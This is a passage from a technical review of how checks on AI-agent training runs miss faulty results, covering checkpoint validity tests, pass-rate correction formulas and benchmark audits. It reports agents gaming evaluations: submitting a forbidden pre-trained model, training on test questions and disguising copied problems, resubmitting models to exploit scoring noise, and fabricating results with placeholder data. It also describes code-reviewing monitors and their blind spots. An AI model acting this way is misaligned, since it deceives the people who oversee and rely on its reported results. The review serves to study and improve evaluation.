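| Optimizer updates | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Converting weights for loading or export | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Starting and coordinating several machines | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
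| Total | 61 | 32 | 29 | 2 | 1 |

Comparisons with a reference found 29 of the 32 silent problems first. This slightly overstates their advantage, because some of these comparisons run before training, ahead of the other checks. At least 16 of the 32 problems were in runs that passed their convergence checks, which is more telling. These figures don't give the share of silent problems that convergence checks miss, because Wen and colleagues give 16 as a minimum and don't report how many of the other 16 problems were in runs that failed.

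The models were new and had unusual layers, so problems were probably more common than they would be in a familiar model on mature software. But the list includes only problems the checks could find. One of the models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had no suitable reference code, so Plumbline could not check its layers. And if a framework runs the same code as the reference, comparing the two won't reveal bugs in that code.

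An agent can write a flawless training program and still produce a faulty run. Of the 61 problems, 27 came from other software that the frameworks rely on. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) examined 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, and identified 77 reproducible silent bugs. The real share of silent bugs is probably higher, since people can't report bugs they haven't noticed. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Chen and colleagues in which 24.3% of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks gave wrong results without a crash.

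### What a falling loss rules out

A clear fall in the loss does rule out faults that keep the model from fitting anything. If no updates reached the weights, or the learning rate were practically zero, the loss would only fluctuate. If the program got the gradient's sign wrong, every factor c in the earlier formula would be −1, and the loss would rise.

Wen and colleagues' convergence checks were good at finding these obvious problems. They were the first to find 21 of the 61 problems, and 20 of those 21 were not silent. One model ran out of memory on its second update because its memory use grew with the square of the text length, and the longest text had 67,877 tokens. Many of these problems stop the run or make it hang, so an exit status or a time limit would catch them too. The loss is most useful for the rest, where the program finishes but training diverged or never made progress.

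The height of the loss curve can be more informative than its direction. In the case from Jiang and colleagues, the faulty program's loss ended up above the correct program's. But the gap was only 3% after 4,000 updates, and detecting it requires knowing what loss a correct run would reach. A low loss can also be misleading, because a language model that has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict will have a lower loss than a correct one.

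## What counts as valid weights

The last of the usual criteria is that the run leaves valid weights behind, and at least seven tests could fit the word "valid". In this table, each test assumes that the file has passed the ones above it:

| Test | What it newly rejects | What it still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The file exists | Runs that never saved anything | Empty or half-written files |
| It loads | Damaged files, missing companion files | Weights for a different network |
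| Names and shapes match | Renamed, missing or wrongly sized weights | Matrices of the right size with the wrong contents |
| All values are finite | NaN and infinity | Untrained weights |
| The weights differ from the starting ones | A model saved before training | Weights that someone else trained |
| They come from this run | Old checkpoints, downloaded models | A checkpoint other than the one the program tested |
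| The reloaded model reproduces the logged test metric | Faults in saving and loading that change the score | Training and test code that share a fault |

The first few tests take seconds and need no GPU. The last one needs the model's code, the test data and often as much computing as the original evaluation.

### Files that don't load

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested whether agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a language model that only continues text into a useful assistant. Each agent had ten hours and one GPU to raise a small base model's score on one benchmark, and had to save its best version in a folder called "final_model". Many runs by the agent Qwen3 Max ended after 30 minutes to three hours without valid final weights. Checking for a file would catch runs that had saved nothing.

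A file can also be incomplete, for example because a timeout killed the program while it was saving. The file size usually shows this. The digit classifier in the Calvin University notebook has about 100,000 weights, so at four bytes per weight, a saved copy should be about 400 kilobytes.

A language model's checkpoint is usually a folder with several files, and good weights can fail to load if one is missing. In one of Rank and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. The evaluation crashed because the folder had no "preprocessor_config.json", a file the software expects because Gemma 3 can also process images. Claude fetched the file from the base model's online repository, and the trained model then solved 28.7% of 150 test problems.

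PyTorch also checks the names inside the file. It stores weights as named arrays and, by default, loads them only if the names exactly match those in the network. In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) had seven agents train models on seven tasks, five times each. After each run, the benchmark's own program loaded the saved checkpoints and scored them outside the agent's workspace.

In three runs of the language-modelling task, two by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one by Claude Opus 4.6, the agent wrapped the model in `torch.compile` before saving it. The wrapper puts "_orig_mod." in front of every name in the saved file, so the scoring program could not load the file and the run got no score. This mistake caused half of the 6 failures in the benchmark's 245 runs. Other agents, including Claude Opus 4.7 in all five of its runs on the task, used `torch.compile` and saved checkpoints that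 loaded.

These three rejections are false fails if the question is whether the training worked. Kampa and colleagues describe the models as otherwise functional, and deleting ten characters from each name would have recovered them. But they kept the strict rule because the task also required a checkpoint that the benchmark could load.

Turning off strict loading would have been worse, because PyTorch then skips any name it can't match. Here it would have skipped every name and left the network with its random starting weights, without raising an error. The task's text uses 65 different characters, so an untrained network would score about log₂ 65 ≈ 6.0 bits per character, while most agents' trained models scored between 2.1 and 2.3. A gap this large is easy to notice, but if only one layer had the wrong name, the score might worsen by just a few per cent.

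### The right shape with the wrong contents

Weights can have the right names and shapes but still have numbers in the wrong places. Wen and colleagues found an example in the language model gpt-oss-20b. When the training framework loaded the released weights, it swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of the model's 32 experts, which are parallel sub-networks.

A small example shows why this is hard to detect. Transposing

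W = [1 2; 3 4] gives Wᵀ = [1 3; 2 4],

where the semicolon separates the rows. For the input (1, 0), W produces (1, 3) and Wᵀ produces (1, 2). Yet both matrices have two rows and two columns, and they contain the same four numbers, so their averages and largest values are also the same. The matrices in gpt-oss-20b were square too, so no shape check failed.

Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. The damaged model was far worse than guessing, since giving every token in its vocabulary of about 200,000 the same probability would produce a loss of about 12.2. Its loss still fell, and the run passed Plumbline's convergence checks, which do not measure how high the loss is. Comparing the first logged loss with that of the released model would have exposed the fault immediately. Wen and colleagues' coding agent found it by reading the code that converts the weights, and a comparison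 of gradients with a reference confirmed it.

A loader can also skip a weight. The weight then keeps the value it had before loading, which is usually a random number that looks like any other weight. Plumbline therefore fills every weight with NaN before it loads the file, so any weight the loader misses stays NaN. This check can't detect a transposed matrix, because the loader has filled all of its entries, so Plumbline also compares the loaded weights with the original checkpoint and requires an exact match.

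NaN can appear during training as well. Most programs log the loss before they apply the update, so if the last update turns the weights into NaN, the loss curve looks normal. The test score may look normal too. Many programs pick the class with the highest output using a function such as NumPy's `argmax`, which returns the first position when every output is NaN. A retinal classifier with NaN weights would then give every photograph grade 0, meaning healthy, and its accuracy would equal the share of healthy eyes in the test set.

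### Weights that training left unchanged

A program that saves its model before training, or gives the optimizer a different copy of the model, produces a file that contains only the starting weights. A success check can detect this by keeping a copy of the starting weights and comparing the saved weights with it.

The comparison should check for any changed weights rather than require most to change, because rounding can leave over 90% of the weights in a bf16 file unchanged. But a change doesn't prove that the model learned anything. AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimizer, shrinks every weight slightly at each update even if the gradient is zero. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each update multiplies every weight by 0.9999, shrinking it by about 10% over 1,000 updates. Some networks also store running averages of their inputs alongside the weights, and these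 change whenever the network processes a training batch, even at a learning rate of zero.

Scores that match the base model's are a second warning sign. In Rank and colleagues' results, the agent GLM 4.7 had the same average as the untrained base models, to one decimal place, on five of the seven benchmarks. Newly trained models would be unlikely to tie that often. Rank and colleagues gave the base model's score to any run they caught cheating, and they may have done the same for runs without a usable model. Submitting unchanged weights would produce much the same pattern, and the published averages don't distinguish between these cases.

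### Weights that came from somewhere else

An agent in PostTrainBench could have scored much higher by submitting someone else's model. The official assistant versions of the four base models averaged 51.1%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 23.2% for the best agent. The abstract of the later conference version reports 27.9% for the best agent. The rules forbade agents to submit an official version, but they had full internet access and could have downloaded one.

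Rank and colleagues report one case in which an agent did this. After repeatedly trying to train the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and producing only garbage, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official assistant version. It wrote in a script comment, "we'll use the instruct model as our final submission". This was 1 of Kimi K2.5's 28 runs, one for each combination of base model and benchmark. Rank and colleagues don't give the number of runs they audited across all agents, so an overall rate isn't available. In an earlier version of the benchmark with simpler instructions, Claude also downloaded an official model instead of training the base model.

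After that, Rank and colleagues changed the instructions and added a judge, an agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex. The judge reads the code from each run and decides whether the run trained only the permitted model and whether it used any test data for training. They acknowledge that the judge can miss violations and can also flag valid runs. Because it examines code and not weights, it would have had much less evidence if Kimi K2.5 had copied the model by hand and left no script.

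The judge flagged forbidden training data far more often than forbidden models. In the audit that found the Kimi K2.5 case, it flagged training data 23 times across five agents, including 12 times across 84 runs of Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times, with a comment that the purpose was to overfit. In one run, Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. The weights in these cases came from the run, so they would pass a check of their origin.

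A success check could also compare the submitted weights with those of known models. Comparing file hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, finds exact copies but fails if the agent saves the same weights in another format. Comparing the weight values directly works across formats. It would also reveal a copy that the agent had trained a little further, because the values would still be close to the original's.

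*AWM* (2026) proposes a more robust method that uses the weight matrices to determine whether a language model derives from a given base model. It is meant to work even after heavy further training. This check wouldn't be enough for PostTrainBench, because the official assistant version derives from the permitted base model and would pass.

Agents can also confuse checkpoint files by mistake. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a set of fixed procedures for PostTrainBench, including a training procedure that standardised where checkpoints are saved. With all the procedures in place, 7.6% of evaluation commands failed. Without the training procedure, 12.0% failed, which Yu and colleagues attribute to confusion about which files to evaluate. Without the procedure for planning and keeping a log, 19.6% failed.

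If an agent evaluates an old checkpoint from the wrong folder, the command finishes normally and returns a score for the wrong model. Starting every run with an empty output folder prevents most of these mix-ups, and recording the checkpoint's hash with the run's identifier makes the rest traceable.

### Reloading, resuming and exporting

The last test in the table starts a new process, rebuilds the network, loads the file and computes the test metric again. This can reveal that a program tested one set of weights and saved another. For example, many programs test a running average of the weights, which often performs better than the latest weights, but some may save only the latest ones. The logged metric may also come from the best epoch while the file holds the weights from the last epoch.

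Reproducing the score requires the same weights, code and configuration. In *1GC-7RC*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an image-segmentation network that averaged its predictions over the original image and two mirrored copies. The same weights would give different predictions in a network without this averaging. In PostTrainBench, Gemini 3 Pro trained a model with one chat template, then found that the scoring script used another. It changed the model type in the configuration file from SmolLM3 to Qwen2 so that the script would use the template from training, and mentioned this in its final message. A reload test that uses the submitted configuration without checking it would accept this change.

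How closely the two scores should agree depends on the metric. An image classifier should get almost exactly the same number of test images right both times, but the score of a language model that samples its answers will vary. If the model solves 37.3% of 150 problems, as the final model in the Gemma run did, sampling alone can give the score a standard deviation of up to 3.9 percentage points.

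If someone wants to resume training, loading the file also has to restore the optimizer's state. Wen and colleagues found a case with GLM-5.3-Flash in which the optimizer didn't restore its count of past updates when the user kept its state on the CPU. The loss after resuming differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%.

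The count matters because Adam uses it to set the size of each update. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. Both start at zero and are too small at first, so after t updates Adam corrects them and moves each weight by

η · [m/(1 − β₁ᵗ)] / √[v/(1 − β₂ᵗ)],

where β₁ and β₂ are constants just below 1. Late in a run, both corrections have practically no effect. Suppose a program restores m and v but restarts the count, so that t is 1 at the next update. With the common values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the update is then √0.001/0.1 ≈ 0.32 times its proper size. With β₂ = 0.95, which many language-model programs use, it is about 2.2 times its proper size. The weights in the file are correct in both cases, so every test in the table could pass.

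Plumbline detects such faults by comparing each GPU's whole training state just after saving with its state just after loading. The two must match bit for bit.

Exporting a model (converting it to the format that other software uses) is harder to check because nobody knows in advance what the trained weights should be. Plumbline avoids this problem by training for one step at a learning rate of zero. The program computes gradients and applies an update as usual, but w − 0·g = w, so the exported weights must equal the originals exactly. Any difference must come from loading, training or exporting. Plumbline also runs the exported model and the original in the same serving software to check that they behave the same way.

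Wen and colleagues found, among other export faults, that two frameworks left out an entire table of weights from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Such a fault doesn't affect the training log, because the program exports the model only after training.

### Scoring by a separate evaluator

A system can evaluate the weights with a separate program that the agent can't change, instead of rerunning the agent's own evaluation. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project at Anthropic that did this. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten unwanted behaviors, such as deception and flattery, out of small language models. For each attempt, an agent wrote a training program, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submitted the resulting weights.

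A separate evaluator loaded the weights and tested the model for the habit in question on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. They knew that a held-out benchmark would also test whether the improvement carried over, but not which benchmark it was. Its data belonged to another user account, and the agents' processes had no permission to read it. The evaluator returned only overall scores.

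For each benchmark, the evaluator computed the share of the possible improvement that the model had achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. On a hallucination benchmark with a baseline of 0.577, a score of 0.70 would count as 0.29. The total was the geometric mean over the benchmarks, or zero if any of them was at or below its baseline. This makes the evaluator a strong test of whether training did anything useful. An agent that submitted unchanged weights would get a positive total only if chance pushed the score above the baseline on every benchmark at once.

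The evaluator's score does not depend on how the agent obtained the weights, so Chen and colleagues used language models to check the code. One monitor looked for forbidden data and for help from larger models. Another compared the code with the method description the agent had written before training. The evaluator scored a method only if both monitors had approved its exact code. But approval alone doesn't prove that the submitted weights came from that code.

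Separate scoring also doesn't prevent an agent from getting a higher score by luck. After the runs, Chen and colleagues searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model so that noise might produce a higher score. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, but Chen and colleagues reported none of the 39 methods as results.

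The evaluator can also miss damage to abilities that it measures poorly or not at all. It rejected any model that scored clearly below the untrained model on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this rule usually caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten selected methods passed, although they all made their models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points.

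## How often runs that pass are correct

Developers often publish the share of runs that passed their success check, but seldom the share of passing runs that were correct, because measuring that requires inspecting the runs. A few studies have measured both, though none used exactly the three usual criteria. They compare an easy test, such as whether the code ran, with a harder one, such as whether the trained model could perform its task.

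### Robot training that runs but doesn't work

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems set up reinforcement learning for simulated robots from a written description of the task. Each system had to write an environment, the code that defines what the robot senses, how it can move, what earns a reward and when an attempt ends. Training in that environment then produced a policy, the network that controls the robot.

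The five tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, making a four-legged robot walk, making a humanoid walk, moving a robot arm to a target, and lifting an object. The systems in the table below tried each task ten times and could revise their code up to five times after seeing errors. Je-Gal and colleagues recorded whether the environment ran without errors, then tested the trained policy in 20 episodes. A policy succeeded if it met the task's requirements in at least 16 of them. The four-legged robot, for example, had to walk for 16 seconds at an average of at least 0.5 metres per second, without falling or turning far off course.

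These are the totals over the five tasks, out of 50 runs per system. ARPG is the system that Je-Gal and colleagues built.

| System | Environment ran | Policy succeeded | Successes as a share of environments that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPG, on GPT-5.2 | 44 | 36 | 82% |
| ARPG, with parts of the specification written in parallel | 47 | 11 | 23% |
| Claude Code, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 | 13 | 28% |
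| Codex, on GPT-5.2 | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with error messages | 31 | 11 | 35% |

Claude Code and Codex produced the same number of successful policies, although Claude Code's environments ran far more often. On the two walking tasks and the lifting task, Claude Code's environments ran in 27 of 30 runs, and none of them gave a successful policy. (With 0 successes in 30, the true success rate could still be as high as about 11%.)

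The two ARPG rows differ only in whether the system writes the goal, variables, constraints and reward in order or in parallel. The normal version writes them in order, so that each can build on the ones before. Writing them in parallel cut the number of successful policies from 36 to 11 but slightly increased the number of environments that ran, so a developer who tracked only crashes would have chosen the parallel version.

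The faults were often in the reward. In one of Claude Code's environments for the four-legged robot, the reward for moving forward was 2·v·h·u, where v is the forward speed, h measures how well the robot faces the right way, and u measures how upright it is. Suppose the robot lurches forward at 0.5 metres per second early in training, with h and u both at 0.4. It earns 0.16, compared with 1.0 if the reward depended on speed alone. It also loses 5 points if it falls and ends the episode early, and it can collect separate bonuses for standing upright and facing forward. The robot may never learn that walking increases its reward. The environment runs without errors, and the average reward could even rise as the robot learns to stand.

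Reinforcement learning can fail even with a reasonable program, so a failed policy doesn't prove that the program was faulty. Je-Gal and colleagues therefore had the environments checked by a researcher who didn't know which system had written them. In ARPG's ten attempts at the lifting task, all ten specifications were valid and nine environments ran, but only four policies succeeded. Some of the other five runs may well have been correct. Claude Code's failures are clearer, because none of its 30 specifications for the walking and lifting tasks passed the researcher's check.

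### Rebuilding published experiments

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on experiments much closer to ordinary machine-learning research. Its 461 tasks came from 51 papers published at two leading conferences in 2024. For each task, the agent got a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It had up to 40 minutes to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion.

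A language model, o3-mini, compared each agent's code with a list of requirements taken from the original implementation. A separate program then ran the code in a clean environment. Kon and colleagues ran only some of the attempts because execution took so long. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Agent and model | Attempts executed | Ran | Ran and implemented the experiment correctly |
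|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 235 | 78 | 35 |
| OpenHands, o3-mini | 420 | 63 | 12 |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 237 | 22 | 3 |
| OpenHands, Amazon Nova Pro | 56 | 15 | 0 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek R1 | 140 | 1 | 0 |
| IterativeAgent, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 111 | 28 | 6 |
| IterativeAgent, Amazon Nova Pro | 215 | 39 | 0 |
| Total | 1,414 | 246 | 56 |

Only 23% of the programs that ran were correct. The share was 45% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while none of the 54 Nova Pro programs that ran were correct. The most common fault in the code was a missing component, such as label smoothing or data filtering. Code without such components is often easier to run.

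Two features of the design affect the 23% in opposite directions. Before running any programs, Kon and colleagues discarded attempts that used fake or placeholder data, so the most blatant false passes were not counted. But o3-mini may have rejected some valid programs because they solved the problem differently from the original authors.

*EXP-Bench* counted an attempt as a complete success only if the design, code and conclusion were right and the program ran. The best combination of agent and model achieved this in about 0.5% of attempts, and the paper's 2026 conference version reports the same figure. Average scores on the separate parts were much higher. OpenHands with o3-mini scored about 20% on each of design, implementation and conclusion, but got all three right in only 1.4% of tasks.

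In the PaperBench benchmark, agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and graders score the attempts against a detailed rubric. Here, too, the average score doesn't show how many attempts were fully correct. An average of 40% could mean that four in ten attempts were perfect and the rest scored zero, or that every attempt scored 40% and none was fully correct.

### Comparing papers with the files behind them

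When an agent also writes up its experiment, an auditor can compare the paper with the code and results. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did this for open-ended research in *MLR-Bench*. The widely quoted figure that about 80% of results were fabricated or invalid comes from ten tasks that Claude Code attempted with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of them, the reported results used synthetic or placeholder data. Chen and colleagues chose the ten tasks by hand from a collection of 201, and even in a random sample, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

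The agent often made up results after its code crashed or a software dependency failed, even though its instructions forbade this. Human reviewers noticed some cases because the numbers were implausible, such as random sampling that scored 0.65 where chance would give about 0.5. The language-model judges caught more because they also had access to the code and logs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of audit with newer models and a larger sample in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* Three agents each wrote 39 papers, three on each of 13 topics in computer science. Two of the researchers then examined every paper, its code and its results files. They focused on questions they could settle, such as whether a reported number matched the results file and whether a cited paper existed.

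| Agent | Papers whose results didn't match the files | Papers with invented references | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 6.8 hours |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 13.0 hours |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 4.1 hours |

Zhang and colleagues also found that agents left out parts of their own plans in some experiments. Claude Code had the lowest rate of such omissions, and Kimi Code was especially prone to them. Codex reported its results most accurately, but many of its experiments were too small to support much of a conclusion. An agent's rank therefore depends on which kind of mismatch the auditor counts.

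Scores also depend on whether the reviewer sees the files. An automated reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code the highest average score, 5.45 out of 10, compared with 4.93 for Codex. When the three agents acted as reviewers and could inspect the files, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points and Codex's by 0.42, which almost closed the gap.

Auditors can also disagree. *Beyond fabrication* analysed a benchmark in which a language-model judge passed only 21 of 135 agent-written submissions for integrity. In the paper's re-check, a different model, running in different software, judged 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and rubric. It passed twice as many of them as the original judge had.

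### What the studies have in common

An average of these rates would mean little because the studies used different models and tasks. *EXP-Bench* and *MLR-Bench* used models from early 2025 or before, while the robot study and Zhang and colleagues used models roughly a year newer. All of these models are behind the best models of December 2026. As for the tasks, a published experiment comes with code and a known result, a robot's reward function has to be invented, and an open-ended project has no reference.

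Small changes to a task's description can affect how often the same model produces a valid specification. When Je-Gal and colleagues gave Codex a shorter, vaguer description of the humanoid task, the number of valid specifications rose from 1 in 10 to 7 in 10. GPT-5.2 on its own produced 1 valid specification in 10 from the detailed description and none from the vaguer one.

The studies all found a large gap between how much ran and how much was correct, though its size varied. In the robot study, 18% to 77% of the environments that ran failed to produce a successful policy, and in *EXP-Bench*, more than half of each model's running programs were wrong. A pass rate needs to be corrected for this gap before it is used to estimate how many runs were correct.

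### From the pass rate to the true rate

The correction needs two numbers: s, the probability that the check passes a correct run, and f, the probability that it passes a faulty one. Let p be the share of all runs that are correct. The correct runs that pass then make up s·p of all runs, and the faulty runs that pass make up f·(1 − p). Together they give the pass rate q:

q = s·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (s − f)·p.

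Solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the earlier example of 100 runs, the pass rate is 0.74, s = 0.95 and f = 0.60, so the formula gives 0.14/0.35 = 0.40, the true share of correct runs.

Dividing by s − f makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. If q is off by one percentage point, the estimate of p is off by 1/(s − f) points, or almost three in this example. If s and f are equal, the pass rate is the same whatever the share of correct runs, so no correction can recover p.

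The next table shows how quickly the estimate gets worse. In every row, 40% of runs are correct, s is 0.95 and the pass rate comes from 100 runs. The third column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for p, counting only chance variation in the pass rate and treating s and f as known exactly. The last column gives the estimate of p from the expected pass rate if the assumed f is five percentage points too high.

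| f | Expected pass rate | Margin of error for p, in points | Estimate of p if f is set 5 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41% | ±11 | 36% |
| 0.20 | 50% | ±13 | 36% |
| 0.60 | 74% | ±25 | 30% |
| 0.80 | 86% | ±45 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 92% | ±106 | Undefined, since f would equal s |

When f is 0.60, a hundred runs can't distinguish a system that is right 20% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. When f is 0.90, they provide almost no information about how often the system is right. More runs reduce the margin of error but don't correct for a wrong value of f.

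Some real checks are in the lower rows. One simple check of an agent's paper is to search for each reported number anywhere in the agent's files. *Beyond fabrication* found that this search accepts 87% to 95% of numbers that the agent took from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Even if it accepted every correctly sourced number, s − f would be at most 0.13 for this kind of error.

Language-model judges can do better, but are far from perfect. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 13 automated detectors that judged whether a robot had handled an object successfully. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of s and 1 − f, so s − f = 2 × 0.77 − 1 = 0.54. With that detector, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate would become an error of almost two points in the estimate.

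### Getting s and f from a hand audit

To estimate s and f, someone has to audit a sample of runs for correctness without relying on the success check. This usually involves reading the code, comparing it with the plan and rerunning parts of the experiment. The sample has to include rejected runs, because an audit of passing runs alone shows what share of them is correct but not how many correct runs the check rejected.

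Suppose a system made 1,000 runs, of which 740 passed and 260 failed. Auditors draw 50 runs at random from each group and find 26 correct runs among the passes and 4 among the failures. Scaled up to all 1,000 runs, the results are:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.52 × 740 ≈ 385 | 0.08 × 260 ≈ 21 | 406 |
| Faulty | 355 | 239 | 594 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

So s is about 385/406 = 0.95 and f is about 355/594 = 0.60. The scaling is essential because the auditors examined a much larger share of the failures than of the passes. Without it, s would be 26/30 = 0.87 and f would be 24/70 = 0.34, and the formula would give a true rate of 76% instead of 41%.

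The table already shows that about 406 of these 1,000 runs were correct, so the formula isn't needed for them. Because only 100 runs were audited, the 95% margin of error around that 41% is about 10 percentage points either way. The formula is useful for the next batch, when the developer knows the pass rate but hasn't audited any runs, provided that s and f stay the same.

A benchmark with known answers can replace part of the manual work. *EnvX* (2025) describes the scoring of GitTaskBench, which has 54 tasks based on public code repositories. One measure checks that the expected output files exist, aren't empty and can be read by the scoring program. Another compares their contents with the right answers. Recording both results for every attempt gives f for the file check directly, at least on similar tasks.

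### Error rates from one system don't fit another

The robot study shows that borrowed values can be badly misleading. If "the environment ran" is the success check and "the policy succeeded" is the truth, then s is 1, because an environment that doesn't run can't produce a successful policy. Codex and Claude Code each had 37 unsuccessful runs. The environment ran in 15 of Codex's, so its f is 0.41, and in 34 of Claude Code's, so its f is 0.92.

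A developer who measured f on Codex and applied it to Claude Code's pass rate of 0.94 would get

(0.94 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.90.

The true figure is 0.26. Both systems had the same tasks, check and revision limit, but Codex's faulty environments often crashed, while Claude Code's almost always ran.

Values of s and f measured on people's work can also be wrong for agents' work. Zhang and colleagues tested the paper-only automated reviewer on 200 human submissions to a machine-learning conference. It favoured accepting 76% of the papers the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected, but only 13% of Codex's papers. The formula then gives a share of (0.13 − 0.52)/(0.76 − 0.52) ≈ −1.6, which is impossible. The reviewer evidently treats a weak paper by an agent differently from a rejected paper by a person, perhaps because the rejected human papers were better.

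Unlike an impossible result, the estimate of 0.90 for Claude Code looks reasonable, so only an audit of Claude Code's own runs would show that it is wrong. A new version of the same agent may need a new audit. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines this problem for coding agents, whose versions change while the language-model judges stay fixed.

### How much chance there is in a published rate

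Even a perfect check would leave some uncertainty when there are few runs. For example, the Medical AI Scientist's published success rate of 0.91 in reproduction mode probably means 52 successes in 57 runs, a count inferred from the rate.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty of such a proportion. It contains every true rate for which the observed rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors. For an observed rate r in n runs, its two ends are

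[r + z²/(2n) ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With r = 52/57 and n = 57, this is (0.946 ± 0.081)/1.067, or about 0.81 to 0.96.

The simpler method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give 0.84 to 0.99, but it works poorly when the proportion is near 0 or 1. For a system that passed 10 runs out of 10, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the next run were certain to pass. The Wilson interval for the same result is 0.72 to 1.

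Both methods assume the runs are independent, but the 57 runs included three for each task, and runs on the same task probably tended to succeed or fail together. So the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the interval shows.

The interval covers only uncertainty in the pass rate and doesn't account for incorrect runs that pass. Nobody has published s, the share of correct runs that pass, or f, the share of incorrect runs that pass, for this system. If s were 0.95, a pass rate of 0.912 would imply that 89% of the runs were correct with f at 0.60, 75% with f at 0.80, and 25% with f at 0.90. Not knowing f therefore adds far more uncertainty than the limited number of runs.

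### When the worse system has the higher pass rate

If two systems have the same s and f, and s is greater than f, the system with more correct runs also has the higher expected pass rate. If f differs, the system with fewer correct runs can have the higher expected pass rate. Suppose two systems each make 100 runs, and the check passes 95% of the correct runs from each.

| | System A | System B |
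|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 40 | 50 |
| Probability that a faulty run passes | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Correct runs that pass | 38 | 47.5 |
| Faulty runs that pass | 36 | 10 |
| Expected passes | 74 | 57.5 |

System A appears to win, with 74 passes to about 58, but System B does more of its work correctly. B would need 72 correct runs to match A's pass rate, almost twice as many as A has.

In the robot study, Claude Code's environments ran in 47 of 50 runs and ARPG's in 44, but ARPG produced nearly three times as many successful policies.

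Such differences in f can easily arise from how systems handle problems. A system that stops and reports an error when its data is missing will have a low f, while one that substitutes random numbers, like the data loader described earlier, will have a high f and, for that reason alone, a higher pass rate.

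## What happens when search or training rewards passing runs

When researchers use a success check only to measure results, a false pass makes the published success rate too high. Many systems also use the check and the test metric to decide which programs to keep, which to ask a model to vary, or which to train a model to imitate. An error in the check then affects later experiments, because the system builds on the runs that benefited from the error.

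### From an idea to a score

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that tests research ideas from language models. A model submits a batch of ideas in plain language, and each idea goes through three stages:

1. The implementer asks a language model for ten versions of the code change that the idea needs. If a version doesn't fit into the existing program, the model can revise it up to twice. The first version that fits goes on.
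2. The scheduler waits for free GPUs and assigns the program to them.
3. The worker runs the program and uploads its scores and logs. If the program crashes, the worker stops, and the idea gets no score.

None of these stages compares the code with the idea. A change "fits" if its text can be inserted into the program, so a simplified version of an idea can pass and be scored under the original idea's name.

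The system worked on two tasks. In the pre-training task, the program trains a 124-million-parameter language model for 25 minutes, and a lower validation loss is better. In the post-training task, the program starts from the GRPO method and trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to improve at mathematics. The score for this second task is the highest validation accuracy reached at any point in the run.

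Si and colleagues defined the completion rate as the share of ideas that returned a valid, non-zero result. When Claude-4.5-Sonnet implemented 50 of its own ideas for each task, the rate was 84% in post-training and 90% in pre-training. When GPT-5 implemented the same ideas, the rates were 42% and 78%. The post-training count fell from 42 ideas to 21, so at least 21 ideas that ran in Claude's version crashed or gave no result in GPT-5's. A search that counted failed runs against the idea would have dropped all of them. Si and colleagues acknowledge that implementation failures add noise to the reward.

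### What the search found

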